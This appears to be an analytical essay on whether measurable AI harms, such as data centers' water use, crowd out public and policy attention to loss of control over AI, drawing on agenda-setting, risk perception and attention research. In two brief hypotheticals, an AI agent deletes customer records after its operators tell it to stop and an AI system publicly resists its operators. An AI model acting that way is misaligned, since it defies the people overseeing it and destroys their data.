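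Slovic traced the public's judgments of risk largely to two clusters of characteristics. The first, which he called *dread*, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. The second, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects, or that scientists do not yet understand. Experts' rankings followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. Experts ranked cars, which kill many people one or two at a time, as the greatest risk.

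Loss of control seems to belong with nuclear power on both counts, since it is new and poorly understood, potentially catastrophic, and uncontrollable by definition. Slovic's work therefore predicts that people will worry about it a lot once they have heard of it, whether or not anyone has put a number on it. Water use should produce less dread, except perhaps in a town where people fear running out. This would be strong evidence against premise 1 if the premise were about worry rather than attention.

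### Indicators and focusing events

Officials must choose which problems to work on before they can compare solutions. The standard account of how they choose is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three "streams" that run through government mostly separately: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have developed, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. An issue has a chance of being acted on when someone joins all three. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

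In Kingdon's account, officials learn of problems in several ways. An *indicator* is a routinely measured figure, such as the unemployment rate, that can signal a need to act. A *focusing event* is an accident or crisis, such as a bridge collapse, that makes a problem visible. Officials also get feedback on programs they already run. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) applies these categories to climate change, where the indicators include carbon dioxide emissions and global temperature, and the focusing events include storms and floods.

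Loss of control over AI has no indicator, unlike data centers' water use. In Kingdon's framework this is a disadvantage, but a focusing event can still put a problem on the agenda without any statistics. The policy stream, which is the set of available solutions, may widen the gap. A town that worries about water can already limit a data center through zoning laws and permits, but it has no ready-made ordinance for keeping AI under human control.

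But indicators often fail to attract attention. Kingdon warned that "data do not speak for themselves", as quoted in Discover Society's *Information Matters…Sometimes* (2017). Doctors' reports of rising opioid deaths in the early 2000s did draw policymakers' attention, but Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* notes that officials ignore many statistical changes or judge them too small to act on. Even the best-known indicator needs politicians to put it on the agenda, according to *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators* (2022), a study of seven countries.

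Because numbers carry weight, interest groups fight over which figure will define a problem, as DeLeo (2017) observes in *Data Matters…Sometimes*. A company that wants to build a data center will prefer to cite water use per prompt, while its opponents will prefer the site's peak demand on a hot day.

The speed at which figures accumulate can matter too. DeLeo studied how the US government prepared for disease outbreaks and found that slowly accumulating cases were more likely than a sudden rush to produce substantial policy change, provided they got officials' attention at all. The gradual rise in avian influenza cases and deaths gave specialists time to develop proposals and politicians time to build coalitions. On this evidence, a measured harm that grows year by year suits lawmaking well. A sudden event may get attention faster but leave too little time to prepare a good response.

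People have to interpret a focusing event, just as they have to interpret a number. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records after its operators tell it to stop. Reporters could describe this as a software bug, careless management or a small case of loss of control, and each description suggests a different remedy. Knaggård calls the people who supply such descriptions *knowledge brokers*. In Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007, the successful brokers were credible and persistent and had access to policymakers. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, for example, had close ties to Sweden's Social Democratic government. An AI researcher with similar access might get officials to take loss of control seriously before anyone has measured it, although Bolin could also point to measurements of carbon dioxide.

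All this supports premise 1 less strongly than it seems to. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book, but also a long-standing complaint that researchers who use its terms define and measure them inconsistently. A more basic difficulty is that premise 1 compares problems that have indicators with equally serious problems that lack them. Researchers can follow an indicator over time to see whether officials pay more attention as it worsens, but a data set of indicators contains no problems that lack them.

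Numbers are also absent from a well-known sociological explanation of which problems get public attention. In 1988, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that social problems compete for scarce attention in the press and other arenas, each of which has room for only a limited number of them. Big Think lists drama, novelty and saturation, when people have heard too much about a problem, among the factors that decide which problems win. None of these requires a statistic, but a regularly published figure can help with novelty. A company's annual report, for example, gives journalists a new reason to write about its water use. By the fourth or fifth annual increase, the figure may contribute to saturation instead.

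### Numbers as protection for officials

The historian Theodore Porter gave a different reason for institutions' attachment to numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that a profession's turn to calculation is more often a sign of political weakness than of maturity, as Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) explains. Trusted professionals look at the data and then use their judgment, while those under suspicion need a method that outsiders can check, so that a decision appears to come from the rules rather than from the official who made it.

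British actuaries in the 19th century largely succeeded in resisting pressure to reduce their judgment to explicit rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less success in the 20th century. When railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies challenged its dams and canals, the Corps responded with increasingly detailed cost-benefit calculations. Trust can make formal rules less important within science, too. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* describes Porter's example of high-energy physicists, who work with highly quantitative data but rely on personal knowledge of one another to decide whose results to believe.

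Porter's argument is about what officials can defend, which may differ from what they think is important. A regulator might privately fear loss of control of AI more than water shortages and still write the water rule, because a company could challenge a rule on loss of control as guesswork. If Porter is right, the advantage of measured harms should grow as trust in regulators falls, and be smallest where a few trusted experts can persuade a minister in private. The argument also implies that teaching officials about quantification fixation would not remove the bias, since an unelected official who relies on a defensible number is responding sensibly to the risk of a lawsuit.

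### How a missing number becomes a zero

An institution that commits to calculation needs some way to handle what it can't calculate. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe described the danger of ignoring it in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a critique of proposals to have jurors combine evidence with a formula. He summed up the attitude as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist" and called its effect the dwarfing of soft variables.

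The main example is a hypothetical murder. A woman has been killed with a knife, and the knife bears a palm print like her boyfriend's. Such prints occur in one person in 1,000. Before hearing about the print, a juror thinks there is a 25% chance that the boyfriend killed her. The lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley had proposed that the juror update this figure with Bayes' theorem, which in this case says:

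chance that he did it = (*a* × 0.25) / (*a* × 0.25 + *b* × 0.75)

Here *a* is the probability of finding such a print if the boyfriend was the killer, and *b* is the probability if he was not. Finkelstein and Fairley set *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.001, the frequency of the print. The answer is 0.997, which sounds like near certainty.

Tribe pointed out that Finkelstein and Fairley had left out two possibilities. A killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, so *a* should be less than 1. More importantly, the real killer might have framed the boyfriend by planting his knife, so an innocent man's print could be there without any coincidence. If each of these possibilities has a probability of 10%, then *a* is 0.9, *b* is about 0.101, and the probability that the boyfriend is guilty falls to 0.75. Finkelstein and Fairley had no figure for framing, and leaving it out of the formula has the same effect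 as setting its probability to zero, though they hadn't argued that framing was impossible.

Tribe concluded that jurors might make more mistakes when only some of the evidence is quantified than when none is. The calculation could also change which question they ask. Statistics can help identify who held the knife but are little help in deciding whether the killing was intentional, and *Trial by Mathematics* warns that jurors would keep focusing on the impressive number.

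Tribe argued this but did not test it experimentally, and one detail in his article is evidence against it. Finkelstein and Fairley had informally surveyed people about the case, and most gave a lower probability of guilt on their own than the formula did. They may have given the statistic too little weight, or they may have sensibly allowed for the possibility that the killer wore gloves or that someone planted the knife. Tribe also accepted that professionals with enough time and training might overcome the problem, and he himself used mathematics to show how much the missing factors mattered.

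Government agencies have more time than jurors, but cost-benefit analysis can lead them into the same error. The method adds up a policy's benefits in money and subtracts its costs. Suppose an agency can afford to enforce only one of two rules. One would require data centers to recycle their cooling water. The other would require AI developers to prove they can shut their systems down, which would prevent some ordinary outages and might also prevent a catastrophe.

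| Per year | Water rule | Shutdown rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measured benefits | $60 million | $10 million |
| Lower chance of catastrophe | None | Not quantified |
| Costs | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net benefit as calculated | +$20 million | −$30 million |

The water rule comes out $50 million ahead. Leaving the benefit of preventing a catastrophe out of the sum has the same effect as entering zero, even though nobody at the agency decided that benefit was worthless. The full analysis may discuss it for several pages, but a busy official or reporter may read only the total.

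The agency could do better by asking how large the missing benefit would have to be. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the shutdown rule would match the alternative if it reduced the yearly chance of one by $50 million / $100 billion, or 1 in 2,000. Officials cannot measure the reduction, but they can ask experts whether one of that size is plausible. In 2003 the White House budget office recommended this kind of *break-even analysis* to US agencies for important effects they could not quantify. The analysis does not settle the matter, because officials must also guess the cost of the catastrophe. If it would cost $10 billion, the rule would have to reduce the chance by 1 in 200, and if it would cost $1 trillion, by only 1 in 20,000.

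Courts can make the same omission. Tribe (1984), in *Seven Deadly Sins of Straining the Constitution Through a Pseudo-Scientific Sieve*, accused the US Supreme Court of adopting cost-benefit reasoning and, among other faults, considering the tangible effects of government practices but not the intangible ones. A court could overlook privacy in this way, for example, because the cost of a surveillance program is easier to calculate than the value of being left alone.

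### When events beat statistics

Climate change had an excellent indicator for decades before it had much public attention. Scientists began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and the concentration rose year after year. But it took the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988 to make global warming a major public concern in the United States. People could feel the heat, although a single hot summer is poor evidence of a long-term trend. Attention later fell while the concentration kept rising.

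The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody directly, so a death count would have shown almost no harm. But its consequences for the nuclear industry were enormous. Slovic argued that people took the accident as a signal that experts didn't understand the technology well enough to control it. An AI system that publicly resisted its operators might send the same kind of signal even if it did little damage.

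A 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, which combined the results of many earlier studies, found that statistics tend to be more persuasive than anecdotes when people are less emotionally involved. Anecdotes tend to outweigh statistics when people are more involved, for example because a threat is severe or concerns their own health.

Premise 1 is therefore most credible for routine decisions, such as permit hearings and regulatory impact assessments, in which officials compare options calmly and must be able to justify their choice. It is much less credible for issues that frighten people or make the front page. A sufficiently alarming incident could put loss of control at the top of the agenda in a single day, even without statistics. But officials writing a rule in response would need to define compliance, and would soon look for something to measure.

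## Whether attention to one problem comes at the expense of another

Even if a number draws attention to a harm, other problems lose out only if attention is scarce, as Premise 2 claims. Communication researchers were debating this long before AI became a public issue. In the early 1990s, a US network newscast fitted 12 to 15 stories into about 22 minutes, and the front page of The New York Times had room for about eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding to the supply of news, but viewers had no more hours in the day. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) concluded from limits like these that agenda-setting is a *zero-sum* process, in which one issue gains attention only when another loses it.

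### A model of competing issues

Many researchers at the time followed a single issue, comparing the amount of news about it with the share of people concerned about it. Zhu objected that this treats each issue as if it had the audience to itself. In a preliminary test with three issues, leaving out the rivals exaggerated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30 to 78%. The alternative model follows an issue and its rivals together:

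change in *P* = *b* × Σ(*M* × *Q*) − *c* × Σ(*N* × *P*)

- *P* is the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem.
- *Q* is the percentage who name a particular rival.
- *M* is the amount of news coverage of the issue.
- *N* is the amount of coverage of that rival.
- *b* is the rate at which coverage of the issue wins over people concerned about rivals.
- *c* is the rate at which coverage of rivals wins over people concerned about the issue.
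- Σ means adding up the results for all the rivals.

The values on the right side of the equation come from the previous period, which was a week in Zhu's test. The equation multiplies coverage by concern because news about one issue can win over only people who are concerned about something else, and news about competing issues can draw away only people already concerned about the first.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 10% of people name loss of control of AI as the most important problem and 30% name data centers. Loss of control gets 20% of the news coverage and data centers get 60%. The rates *b* and *c* are both 0.5.

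| | Points gained from own coverage | Effect of data center coverage | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 3 | −0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = −3 | 0 |
| Data center coverage rises to 0.8 | 3 | −0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = −4 | −1 |
| Same coverage, but *c* is −0.1 | 3 | +0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = +0.8 | +3.8 |

Concern about the two issues is steady at the starting point because it is in the same 1-to-3 ratio as their coverage. When data center coverage rises to 0.8, concern about loss of control drops from 10% to 9% in the first week. If the two issues keep exchanging people at these rates, it drops to 8.5% in the second week and eventually settles at 8%, when the ratio of concern matches the new 1-to-4 ratio of coverage. A one-third increase in data center coverage therefore reduces concern about loss of control by a fifth, even though reporters write as much about loss of control as before.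 If they had also halved their coverage of loss of control to make room, concern about it would have dropped 2.5 points in the first week instead of one.

In the last row, *c* is negative, so news about data centers leads some people to name loss of control. This could happen if reporters visiting a data center also asked what the AI inside it might do. The model allows attention to one problem to either increase or reduce attention to the other, so the sign of *c* has to be estimated from data.

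### The deficit, the Gulf War and the recession

Zhu estimated the rates for the three problems that Americans most often called the country's most important between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the economic recession. The data covered 48 weeks and combined 16 opinion polls with a count of stories on the front page of The New York Times and on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC.

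In the table, a positive coefficient means that coverage of one issue won over people concerned about the other.

| News about | People concerned about | Coefficient | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | About 0.53 | The deficit gained people |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | The war gained people |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | The recession gained people |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | The recession gained people |
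| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | Possibly chance |
| Recession | War | About 0.2 | Possibly chance |

People shifted their attention from the deficit to the war, and from the war to the deficit, at similar rates but at different times. News about the war drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the US-led coalition built up its forces. In between, a budget fight that briefly shut down the federal government in October drew attention back to the deficit.

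Attention to the recession rose when either the war or the deficit was in the news. Zhu's explanation is that reporters covering those two problems often speculated about the damage to the economy, so their stories were partly about the recession too.

Zhu still considered competition the norm, since four of the six relationships pointed that way. But two of those four, both involving news about the recession, are too weak to distinguish from chance. A stricter count is two cases of competition, two in which coverage of one issue helped another, and two that are unclear.

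The 48 weeks of data also come from only 16 polls, and Zhu filled the gaps between them by drawing straight lines. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of the answers in those polls, and the test ignored shifts to and from all other answers. National percentages can't show whether any individual switched from one issue to another. Concern about the deficit could have fallen because retirees lost interest, while concern about the war rose among students who had never thought about the deficit.

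### Sixty years of polls and one ferry

Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analyzed a much longer record, the Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Here too, issues mainly competed, and the balance between competition and cooperation stayed the same even as cable television, the web and social media arrived. If more channels had increased the total attention available, competition should have eased.

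The poll question itself accounts for some of this competition. If each person gives one answer, the percentages have to add up to 100, so one issue can gain only if others lose. With 11 possible answers that all fluctuate equally, this constraint alone would make the average correlation between any two of them −0.1. Someone who becomes alarmed about a war may switch their answer from the deficit to the war while staying just as alarmed about the deficit. So the question measures *priority*, or what people put first, rather than attention or worry.

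Arithmetic can't easily explain why some kinds of issues compete more than others. Peng and Zhu found more competition between issues that involve material values, which in political science roughly means prosperity and physical safety. Issues that involve postmaterial values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to cooperate. An electricity bill is a material issue. Loss of control over AI is harder to classify, but people who fear it mostly fear for their safety. If that makes it a material issue too, the two should compete.

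Studies of news coverage can test this without relying on a poll question. In April 2014 the South Korean ferry Sewol capsized, and more than 300 people died, most of them high school students. Many South Koreans blamed the government for botching the rescue, but the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, soon became a second target of blame. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, counted mentions of the government and of Yu in 122 days of coverage of the disaster. News sites covered the government less on days when they covered Yu more. A rise of one standard deviation in coverage of Yu was associated with a fall of 0.29 standard deviations in coverage of the government.

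The pattern was at least as strong in two liberal newspapers as in two conservative ones, although the liberal papers had no wish to protect the conservative president. It also appeared on Twitter (coefficient −0.36) and on blogs (−0.25). Neither has limited space, so Jang and Park suggest that the limit may be the human mind. But tweets about Yu tended to follow news stories about him, so Twitter users may have copied the newsrooms' choices.

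Some politicians and activists suspected the government of promoting Yu as a scapegoat. Jang and Park could not establish whether it did, but their results suggest the tactic could work. An organization may reduce coverage of one subject more effectively by giving reporters a more interesting one than by asking them to stop covering it.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. A *finite pool of attention* would mean that when people give more attention to one threat, they give less to others. Researchers could test both ideas during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it was a huge new threat that arrived suddenly and had little to do with existing ones, such as climate change.

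*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys, tweets and news articles from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber was on the research team, and the results gave little support to her own hypothesis. The team's earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reports that when a person's worry about COVID rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Psychologists call this spillover *affect generalization*.

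In the UK, too, climate change got less attention on Twitter during the COVID pandemic, but people considered it almost as serious as before. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious they considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID. Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

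Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, used counts of every link that Facebook users in the United States shared from August 2019 to December 2020. In late March 2020, the median daily share of links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05%. The absolute number also fell sharply, so the drop in share was not only the result of people posting more about other topics. Sharing of climate links recovered for a while that autumn, probably because of record wildfires, even though the pandemic was far from over. Attention that one crisis takes from a problem can therefore return quickly when a related event occurs.

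### Why the studies disagree about worry

Other research on Twitter suggests that worry fell as well. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that when COVID cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Stony Brook University's release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), gives yearly totals of about 8 million climate tweets in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. The total fell in 2021 even though Twitter had more users and traditional media covered climate change more. This is good evidence that the public's attention was limited, and not just the supply of news.

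The yearly comparison probably exaggerates the pandemic's effect, because attention to climate change was unusually high in 2019 and would likely have fallen somewhat anyway. After the activist Greta Thunberg spoke at the United Nations that September, web searches for climate change reached levels not seen in years, according to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

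The emotional content of tweets is also weaker evidence about worry than a survey of the same people. Suppose 100 people tweet about climate change, 40 of them fearfully, and 30 of those 40 switch to tweeting about COVID. The share of climate tweets that are fearful falls from 40% to 14%, even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a follow-up study of nearly 24 million tweets, again found less fear and anxiety when COVID surged, but the link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. A fixed pool of worry doesn't predict that weakening, unless people had grown so used to the pandemic that case numbers no longer tracked their worry about it.

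Another apparent conflict is easier to resolve. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) used a much larger British panel, surveyed in November 2019 and June 2020, the month of Evensen and colleagues' second survey. The share who named climate change as the most important issue fell by about half a percentage point. Asked to balance the environment against economic growth on a scale from 0 to 10, people moved about a quarter of a point toward growth. These are changes in priority, and a person who has just lost a job can consider climate change as serious as ever but no longer name it as the most important issue. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* uses the term *rational prioritization* for the deliberate version of this, in which people under an acute threat choose to put up with a chronic one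 for a while.

People facing a severe threat may even worry more about other threats. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, conducted about a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected. The survey has no prewar baseline, and people who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of every scale. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a small, fixed amount of worry, since a war would use up much of it.

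Attention and worry aren't fully separate, however. CU Boulder describes experiments in which 100 students and 100 other adults saw pictures of 12 environmental hazards flash on a screen. The researchers subtly steered their attention, for example by asking them to press a key whenever they saw a wildfire. A few seconds of attention to a hazard were enough to make participants later rate it as more severe and more frightening, and in one experiment they were also more willing to write to Congress about it. By the same logic, a problem that disappears from the news for long enough might seem less serious.

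That did not happen to climate change in Britain within 14 months, perhaps because people there had known about it for decades. Evensen and colleagues suggest it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Loss of control over AI is a newer idea to most people, so their opinions about it are probably less settled and might fade faster without regular reminders.

The crowding-out claim is about attention, so the pandemic research mostly supports premise 2. A poll showing steady fear of AI can't rule out crowding out, because people's fear of climate change held steady during the pandemic while their attention to it collapsed. But COVID was an extreme test. From March to August 2020, UK tweets containing "covid" were about ten times as common as tweets containing "climate" had been before the pandemic. Lockdowns also stopped climate marches, and the United Nations postponed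 its 2020 climate summit by a year, so there was less climate news to notice. A dispute over a data center's water permit takes up far less attention and doesn't stop AI safety conferences from taking place.

### Two problems with one cause

Climate change and COVID have largely separate causes, whereas data centers' water use and loss of control are both consequences of building AI. Sisco and colleagues report in a poster that as attention to COVID rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so reporters could hardly cover the pandemic without covering unemployment. News about the Gulf War increased attention to the recession in much the same way.

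Attention to different environmental problems often rises together too. On Sweden's main public television news, coverage of one kind of environmental problem tended to increase along with coverage of others between 1961 and 2010. In *Paving the way or crowding out*, Boscarino (2015) used archived websites from 1998 to 2013 to count the issues that eight national environmental groups in the United States, including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace USA, said they were working on. The groups tended to work on more issues after making climate change a priority. Boscarino had expected to find that they had dropped wildlife and pollution, as critics claimed.

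A longer list of issues doesn't prove that the older ones got as much staff time as before, and a growing organization might have added issues anyway. But Boscarino also describes climate change becoming a "macro issue", under which groups organized their other campaigns. A group that protects birds can keep doing that work and present it as a response to a warming climate. The same could happen with AI if campaigners treated water use, lost jobs and loss of control as parts of one complaint about how companies are building it.

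Problems with a shared cause can still compete for attention. After the ferry disaster, the government and the ferry's owner competed for coverage because each could be blamed instead of the other. The deficit and the Gulf War competed even though paying for a war can add to the deficit. A shared cause seems to matter less than whether someone writing about one problem has a reason to mention the other. A reporter covering lost jobs in 2020 had to mention the pandemic, but a reporter covering a data center's water permit can write a complete story without asking whether anyone could shut down the AI running there.

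Campaigners could supply the missing reason. Limits on data centers would conserve water and might also slow the development of more capable AI, so a group that fears loss of control has a reason to join a local campaign over water. If reporters then quote the group, news about water could draw attention to loss of control, as in the last row of the invented example. But if local campaigners avoid the subject because talk of runaway machines might lose them votes at a zoning meeting, the two problems would still compete for the space editors give to AI.

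However, that space can grow, and a measured harm may cause the growth. If readers' anger about their electricity bills leads a newspaper to expand its AI coverage, the newspaper may publish more stories about loss of control than it otherwise would, even if they make up a smaller share of its AI coverage.

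## What surveys, experiments and news coverage show about AI

Premise 3 is that measured AI harms have already taken attention from hard-to-measure risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a large set of experiments to test the opposite claim, the distraction hypothesis. They asked whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about the harms AI is causing now.

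The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

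In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

### Headlines about catastrophe

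Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also report P-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means chance is an unlikely explanation. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
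|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
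| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Six of the last seven effects are positive, but all seven would be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks. Most of the six are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest, from February, suggests that alarm about one kind of AI risk can spread to another.

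The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff. But the same participants rated immediate risks as more likely, if anything, so it isn't clear that they were less concerned overall. The drop in perceived impact also did not replicate in June. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the unadjusted June P-value of 0.45 runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May. Half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so a real effect in Britain remains possible, but with so many hypotheses tested, chance is a simpler explanation.

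People in all groups tended to rate existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. People probably give anything serious a high score, and a ten-point scale can't show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another. The similar ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that people think human extinction would matter about as much as misinformation or biased decisions.

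The ratings also measure worry, which the research on COVID and climate change found to be much less limited than attention, and a participant can give every risk a 10. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks or sign a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to making them choose, but they tested the distraction hypothesis with the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

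### Headlines about present harms

Testing the crowding-out claim requires asking the reverse question, whether news about present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. The experiments collected the necessary data, because some participants read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones. The article charts these ratings, but its text gives no estimate of the effect. The data and code are in a public archive, so others can calculate it.

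That calculation could produce a different result from the published one, because one issue's effect on another can differ from the reverse effect, as Zhu's estimates for the Gulf War and the recession suggest. Concern about AI catastrophe might be easier to change than concern about present harms, since people have less experience to base it on. Headlines about biased hiring software could make catastrophe seem far-fetched, or they could make it seem more plausible by showing that companies release systems they don't fully control.

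Even this comparison would only partly test the claim. The immediate risks that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, but not water or electricity use. Of these risks, only bias has a well-developed set of measures. If the headlines had an effect, it would show that present harms compete with future ones for attention, but not that being measurable gives present harms an advantage.

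A direct experiment would give one group a news story about a data center that will use 700,000 gallons of water a day, a second group the same story with "a large amount of water" in place of the figure, and a third group a story about something unrelated. Everyone would then choose one of several articles to read next, or divide a dollar among several campaigns, with loss of control of AI as one of the options. If measurable harms crowd out hard-to-measure risks, both water groups should choose or fund the loss-of-control option less than the third group does. If the number itself contributes, the group that saw it should choose or fund that option least.

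### Searches and grants in 2023

The experiments measured people's responses just after they had read a few headlines. In a 2023 analysis, Grunewald looked for the same kind of distraction over several months by checking whether heavy coverage of concern about extinction that spring had reduced interest in AI's present harms.

Attention to AI ethics mostly had not fallen. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organizations were about as common as before, or more common, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster. Grants also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

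Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on this analysis to conclude that the distraction hypothesis is largely unsupported. They also cite it as suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can increase attention to other risks. They still allow for some competition over which remedies to pursue. For example, developers worried about present harms might work on removing bias from a model's training data, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

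The main difficulty with the search data is the rise in overall interest in AI. ChatGPT's popularity could have increased searches for both extinction and algorithmic bias, which would hide any competition between them. Grunewald tried to correct for this with a statistical model that included general interest in AI. In most cases, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest negative effect was on copyright searches, which were 0.3 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of interest in extinction. Copyright searches still rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, more than searches for any other subject in the analysis. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the added interest in extinction. But the estimates are reliable only if no hidden factor affects both kinds of search, so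 Grunewald considered them weak evidence.

The grants have a different weakness. Foundations often take months to approve one, so the August grant may reflect priorities from before the spring.

In the same data, searches about extinction risk fell back after the spring while interest in AI ethics kept growing. Search interest usually falls after a burst of news, whatever else people are searching for, so this pattern may not support premise 3, even though it resembles what the premise predicts.

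### What journalists covered

The best available counts for press coverage end in 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analyzed English-language articles about AI published by news outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to summarize and categorize every negative effect each article mentioned, which yielded 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles.

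Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of the articles and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and content safety risks, such as AI-generated child abuse material, in 8.3%. Existential risks, which included loss of control, appeared in 7.2%. Environmental risks, which included energy and water use, came last at 1.9%. An article could count in more than one category.

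The next table breaks the two largest categories into their main subjects and compares each subject's coverage with how easily people can measure it.

| Subject | Share of articles | How measurable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% | Poorly, for lack of a baseline |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | Mainly in experiments |
| Privacy | 13.6% | No agreed unit |
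| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | Well, but with competing rates |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% | Only some components |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% | Well, for a building |

News coverage of AI harms did not track how easily they can be measured. Environmental harm is among the easiest harms to measure, but it received about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. Privacy received slightly more coverage than discrimination, although discrimination is easier to measure. Editors probably chose to cover lost jobs and election deepfakes because they affected many readers or made good stories.

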